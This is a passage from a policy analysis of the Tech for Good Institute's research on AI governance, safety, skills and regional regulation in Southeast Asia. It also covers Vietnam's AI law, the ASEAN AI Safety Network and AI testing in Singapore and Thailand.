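- Governments should reduce the financial risk of retraining, through support that depends on income and unemployment protection linked to finding new work. Industry should share the cost.
- Training institutions should use current labour-market data and plan for several possible futures.

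This improves on the November brief, which relied heavily on certificates. It also identifies who should help pay, though the Institute's summary gives no amount.

The Institute's work on small firms may reach policymakers more directly. It leads the digital transformation workstream of the ASEAN Think Tanks Summit, which develops policy recommendations with the ASEAN Secretariat's support, according to SIIA, the Singapore research institute that coordinates the summit. The Tech for Good Institute presented its findings at the summit in Jakarta on 14 September 2026 and led a panel on how small firms can adopt AI responsibly.

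The Institute had held discussions on the subject since April. *Charting the Future* (2026), its summary of the first, reports that 79% of workers who use AI taught themselves, and that half of the small firms not using AI blame a lack of skills. It also reports that more than three-quarters of small firms already use AI tools on digital platforms, and that 73% think these tools help them compete. Platform companies such as Grab, which founded the Institute, have an obvious interest in those last two findings.

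More training programmes may not be enough. In *AI for Good*, an article republished by ADB, the Institute's programme director, Nasruddin, points out that firms often do not use existing government support because they have not heard of it or think it is too complicated. AI can also erode skills that workers already have. Participants at the July 2026 workshop described junior specialist doctors who had lost the ability to diagnose some conditions after the rapid introduction of AI imaging tools. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that training people to use AI does not necessarily preserve their ability to work without it.

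### Should the Philippines copy Vietnam?

*The Second-Mover Advantage*, a guest article published by the Tech for Good Institute, urges the Philippines to learn from Vietnam's AI law, since a country that legislates second can adopt what worked elsewhere and avoid what failed. The Philippines is drafting an omnibus bill, the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act, while individual agencies make their own AI rules.

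Philippine lawmakers can study how Vietnam's AI law is drafted, including its risk tiers and its provision for regulatory sandboxes, but they cannot yet learn much about its effects because it has been in force only since March 2026. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* describes the law as more a framework for steering technology already in use than a way to prevent harm. Lawmakers who mainly want prevention may need a different model.

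The Philippines may also have a more basic problem than which model to choose. Members of Congress have filed at least 50 AI-related bills and resolutions, according to the Inquirer article *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*. Like the participants at the Manila discussion in May, the article prioritizes coordination over a single comprehensive law. It adds that any framework needs studies, trained staff and capable institutions, and suggests an existing agency might take the lead.

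### Flexible or firm rules

The Institute generally prefers flexible rules. In its July workshop summary, it describes safety policy as moving from "rigid mandates towards flexible, outcome-based approaches". It prefers flexibility because laws risk becoming outdated, regulators are short of staff, and ASEAN's members would struggle to agree on anything stricter.

Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) goes further, calling for binding AI governance across ASEAN. It suggests that Singapore could continue the work as chair if the Philippines did not finish it in 2026. In a 2024 event summary, the Institute described enforceable frameworks as increasingly vital, though such summaries often relay participants' views.

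Voluntary rules do little for someone wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty credit-scoring tool, unless another law provides a remedy. They also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because competitors can save money by skipping tests. The Institute's own proposals also need some binding rules. Governments can share principles without a law, but Vietnam would be unwise to accept Singapore's test reports unless someone could penalise testers for false reports.

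## How does the Institute treat AI safety, risk and responsible use?

The Institute's staff mostly treat AI safety as protection from harms that people already face, such as scams, biased systems and leaked data. They want people to trust AI enough to use it. Some guest authors also write about AI agents that institutions cannot audit and the region's shortage of people who can test a model.

### What the staff mean by safety

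Ming Tan, the founding executive director, took a broad view of AI safety in *Enabling safe and inclusive use of AI in Southeast Asia*, an article from about 2023. Tan first points out that Southeast Asians speak more than a thousand languages and dialects, but over half of the web content that developers use to train many models is in English. Tan warns that AI could therefore carry existing inequality and historical bias into digital life, and recommends more local data and local products. The main example is GrabMaps, which Grab built partly from its drivers' knowledge of alleys missing from ordinary maps. This local knowledge made the map more useful rather than safer. The article does not mention that Grab founded the Institute.

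Tan also discusses data protection, where the six countries were at very different stages. Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines had passed their laws over a decade earlier, while Indonesia and Vietnam were only starting to apply theirs.

Tan draws on the Institute's research into digital financial services, which found that people who trust technology in general do not necessarily trust a particular service. One of the most consistent predictors of trust was whether they thought the provider had integrity. Tan concludes that companies must show evidence that they follow their principles, and points to practical help such as AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit. This is sensible advice, but the finding is about what customers believe, and a well-liked bank could run a faulty credit model for years without losing their trust.

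Users need new skills too. About 100 million of the region's 460 million internet users had come online in the previous three years, and Tan wants them to learn "algorithmic literacy". This includes recognising AI-generated content, understanding bias and continuing to make their own decisions.

In the March 2025 edition of its annual report, the Tech for Good Institute treats "safety and trust" as a separate policy area from AI. That area covers online business, where the main threats are scams, fraud and online harm. On AI, the staff write that governments want to prevent "misuse" while avoiding "missed uses". Misuse includes a criminal cloning someone's voice, and missed uses include a clinic never adopting a helpful diagnostic tool. Counting both as losses is reasonable, especially in countries short of doctors. But these two categories leave out systems that cause harm when used as intended,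 such as a welfare program that wrongly cuts off a family.

The same edition reports that in the five countries other than Singapore, 72% of employees had used generative AI, but only half of the employees surveyed thought their managers knew. The Institute's staff call this a gap in oversight. An employer will struggle to stop workers from pasting customer records into a chatbot if it does not know they are using one.

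The 2026 roundtables produced three priorities, which the Institute calls the 3S: safety, sovereignty and skilling. In its July workshop summary, the Institute describes safety as the foundation for AI adoption and gives the Philippine AI governance framework as an example. It lists the framework's aims as sound governance, AI-ready data systems, better capabilities and more infrastructure. Only sound governance is clearly about safety, while the other aims would mainly help the country use more AI.

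The summary also treats the junior doctors' loss of diagnostic skills only as a workforce problem, although it could hurt patients. If safety is meant to support adoption, it is unclear what a government should do when the safe choice is to adopt AI more slowly, or not at all.

### Cross-border harm and missing expertise

Two guest articles come from Malaysia's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (MYCentre4IR). The first, *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* (Yeoh and Tan, 2025), names three concerns: falling behind on adoption, unsafe AI with unintended consequences, and malicious use. The second of these concerns covers the welfare program that the Institute's pair of terms leaves out. (This Tan is Jun-E Tan of the Khazanah Research Institute.)

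Yeoh and Tan argue that governments must work together because AI harms cross borders. Their example is the scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia, which have used AI to automate fraud and reach more victims. They put the losses at US$18–37 billion in 2023, and cite an estimate that traffickers forced more than 200,000 people to work on the scams. They do not say how much of the loss involved AI. The example also exposes a weakness in the Institute's method, since its six-country comparison includes neither Myanmar nor Cambodia.

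The second article, by Woo and Yeoh, is about expertise. They write that the region has limited ability in four kinds of technical work:

- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses
- benchmarking and evaluation
- alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend
- threat modelling, which works out who might abuse a system and how.

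According to the Institute's research, the United States, Britain, Korea and Japan are well ahead in the skills needed to assess AI models. A government without these skills has to rely largely on what a developer says about its own model.

### Agents that nobody can audit

The Indonesian researchers Noer and Putra describe three problems they think current law misses. In "shadow autonomy", an institution cannot monitor or audit the decisions its AI agents make. In "shadow identities", it cannot verify who or what is operating an agent. "Shadow code" is AI-written software that a public body deploys without knowing whether it is secure. They also warn that agents could carry out advanced cyberespionage.

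Noer and Putra cite Robodebt as an example of all three problems occurring at once. This Australian scheme averaged people's incomes to decide whether they had received too much welfare, and sent false debt notices to people whose working hours varied. The comparison overstates the case, because income averaging is simple arithmetic and needs no AI agent. Robodebt does support a narrower warning that an automated system without human checks can wrongly penalise many poor people before anyone stops it. That warning matters for Indonesia's plan to use AI in deciding who gets cash transfers.

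The Institute proposes a "rolling review" of Indonesia's rules every two or three years, so that the government can update them without rewriting the whole framework. It also wants regulatory sandboxes, which Indonesia already uses in health and finance, to cover AI agents in other high-risk sectors. The review is a good idea, but two or three years looks too long to wait, given how quickly Indonesia's 2025 drafts began to go out of date.

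None of these articles deals at length with loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Woo and Yeoh mention "existential risks" once, saying that the global debate has moved on to them and that Southeast Asia should be represented in it. One web search found no Institute publications on loss of control or catastrophic risk, but this is weak evidence because a single search can easily miss a passage in a long report.

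### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

The ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe, is a planned regional body that would help governments share knowledge and build technical skills. Malaysia leads the project. ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025) lists the network's aims as safety research, responsible adoption and harmonised standards.

The Network would support two existing ASEAN groups, the senior digital officials and the working group on AI governance. Yeoh and Tan also hope it will give ASEAN a single voice in global talks on AI safety, which richer countries dominate. Neither role would let the Network inspect a company's model or keep it off the market. The Network also differs from an AI safety institute, which ISIS Malaysia defines as a state-backed body that evaluates the most advanced models. According to CADE's *ASEAN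 launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the founding declaration names civil-society groups as participants alongside governments and industry.

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, and its leaders adopted the declaration that October. In between, MYCentre4IR carried out the feasibility study and consulted the member states for Malaysia's digital ministry, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*. Woo and Yeoh know the subject well, but because they work for MYCentre4IR, which helped design the Network, they are unlikely to ask whether ASEAN needs the Network.

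The ASEAN AI Safety Network is late. In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* reported that the first rollout was due by early 2026. In July 2026, Woo and Yeoh wrote that Malaysia was still setting up the secretariat. The Network will also need people who can test AI systems, and Woo and Yeoh say the region has few of them.

### Testing in Singapore and Thailand

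Singapore has done the most practical testing. Its AI Safety Institute belongs to an international network of such institutes, through which Singapore and Japan published a joint testing report in February 2025. The testers checked whether a language model's guardrails against harmful answers still work outside English. They covered ten languages and five categories of harm, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new AI safety initiatives announced including the Global AI Assurance Pilot*. Such testing addresses Ming Tan's point about language, since a model can refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language.

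Singapore also launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot that month. The pilot paired testing firms with companies already using generative AI, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, published by MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry. Testing a product in use can reveal faults that a test of the underlying model would miss. For example, a hospital's chatbot may give bad advice because it retrieves the wrong document, even if the model works well. Singapore published the pilot's main lessons on 29 May 2025 and used them to write a starter kit for testing such products, according to a release on PR Newswire (2025).

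In May 2026 the country announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in Asia. Accreditation could help build the trust in foreign testers that the Institute's proposal for mutual recognition requires.

Thailand ran its first AI red-teaming exercise during a week of events in Bangkok from 29 June to 3 July 2026. Tanaset reports in his guest article that the exercise tested the banking sector against attacks on its AI. The organiser, a centre within the agency that would enforce Thailand's AI Act, also released 12 toolkits for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems. Tanaset does not say what the testers found or whether any bank fixed a weakness, so the exercise shows only that Thailand has begun this work.

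### Measuring a "confident digital society"

The Institute has its own way of measuring how ready people are for AI and other new technology. It works much like an index, though the Institute calls it a framework. Tech for Good Institute's *A Framework for Confident Digital Society* (2025), a working paper, divides the subject into four areas:

- **Quality access:** whether people have affordable and reliable internet.
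- **Meaningful participation:** whether they can use digital services and public data in daily life.
- **Productive potential:** whether workers and firms have the skills and conditions to benefit from new technology.
- **Digital resilience:** whether the country can handle cyberattacks, environmental costs and new regulatory problems.

The first two areas make up a country's foundations, and the other two make up its future-readiness. A country with good internet and widely used digital services, but few advanced skills and weak cyber defences, would have strong foundations but low future-readiness.

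Only a few of the proposed indicators bear directly on AI or on how governments respond to new technology.

| Indicator | How the working paper would measure it | Proposed source |
|---|---|---|
| AI and algorithmic literacy | Availability | Still to be decided |
| Optimism about emerging technologies | Share of survey respondents | Ipsos survey on AI |
| Concern about losing jobs to automation | Share of survey respondents | Ipsos survey on AI |
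| Government's adaptability to emerging technologies | Score | Network Readiness Index |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Scale | The Institute's own study of sandboxes |

The most relevant indicator, AI literacy, had no data source in January 2025. Data for the survey questions is easier to get but harder to interpret, because someone who worries about automation may be poorly prepared for it or may understand it better than an optimist does. The resilience indicators cover phishing sites, scam losses and cybersecurity laws, but not AI incidents or tests of AI systems.

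Some of the working paper's other choices suit Grab. It treats wide use of digital platforms, and the absence of laws that keep data inside a country, as signs of readiness. There are independent arguments for each, but a government that requires local storage of health records to protect privacy would look less ready.

The Tech for Good Institute's *Realising a Confident Digital Society*, published at the end of December 2025, applies the framework to the six countries and includes Brunei, Cambodia and Laos for context. It finds solid foundations but uneven future-readiness. The average share of people using the internet rose from 48.9% in 2015 to 85.4% in 2023, while online threats and limited skills contributed to growing distrust. Speakers at the launch said that readiness for AI also requires responsible governance, secure systems, good data and investment in people, according to the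 Institute's *Report Launch* (2026). The working paper's indicators cover some of these requirements but do not measure how well a government oversees AI.

### How Brookings and Cambridge see the risks

In August 2025, Brookings and the organisation AI Safety Asia published *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, which covers eleven countries. Its contributors include the head of AI governance and safety at Singapore's IMDA, a policy officer at the European AI Office and the founder of Apart Research, an AI safety research group. The Institute's annual report relies more on specialists in national law and policy.

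Brookings pays more attention to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, than the Institute does. Its separate commentary *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement* argues that a region without a voice in global talks will be more vulnerable to frontier risks, and shares the Institute's concern about organised cybercrime. It asks American and European safety programmes to work with Southeast Asian experts, test safety features in local languages, share computing credits and exchange staff. Much of this advice is for governments outside the region, while the Institute mainly addresses those inside it.

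Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (October 2025) is closer to the Institute's work in subject but more critical of voluntary rules. According to its web summary, only 33% of people in Southeast Asia believe AI will mostly benefit society, which is below the global average. Women are less optimistic than men, particularly where fewer people have digital access. Many people worry about data security, and those worries are linked to lower trust in AI.

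Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy finds few enforceable safeguards in the region. It asks governments to consider women's needs and environmental costs, train more people and build regional institutions. It also finds that people are more optimistic about AI in countries with more responsible governance. This fits the Institute's view that safety supports adoption, but it does not prove that better rules cause optimism, since richer countries may have both.

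The Institute's framework uses optimism as a sign of readiness, so the region's doubts would count as a weakness. Those doubts may be reasonable if, as the Cambridge group finds, people have little enforceable protection.

### Present harms and imported risks

There is a good case for addressing AI's present harms first. Criminals are already using AI to cheat people, and Indonesia is about to let it influence who receives welfare. Regulators are short of staff and skills, and Indonesia's dependence on foreign AI, which Noer and Putra stress, limits the reach of its laws. A ministry in Jakarta or Manila can't decide how a company in California trains its next model, but it can check whether a welfare system is wrongly cutting families off.

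The same dependence is a reason to worry about frontier models. A country that imports a model also imports its faults, and may add new ones by using it in languages and institutions in which its developers never tested it. If a bank, a hospital and a tax office all use agents built on the same foreign model, one flaw could affect all three at once. The developer might find the flaw first, but would not have to warn the government unless a law or contract required it.

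Importing countries have some leverage. They can test models in their own languages, require reports of serious incidents and set safety conditions when public bodies buy AI. Yeoh and Tan argue that a bloc of 700 million people would have more weight in negotiations with large technology companies than any member alone. These steps cost far less than building a frontier model, and most would also help with present harms. The people who test a Thai bank's AI against attack could learn to test a government's AI agents.

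Scarce capacity is therefore a good reason to start with scams and welfare systems, but not to leave frontier risks out of the definition of safety. A government with a scam hotline still needs people who can test new models, or an agreement with someone abroad who has tested them, to learn whether those models can find weaknesses in the software that runs its power grid.
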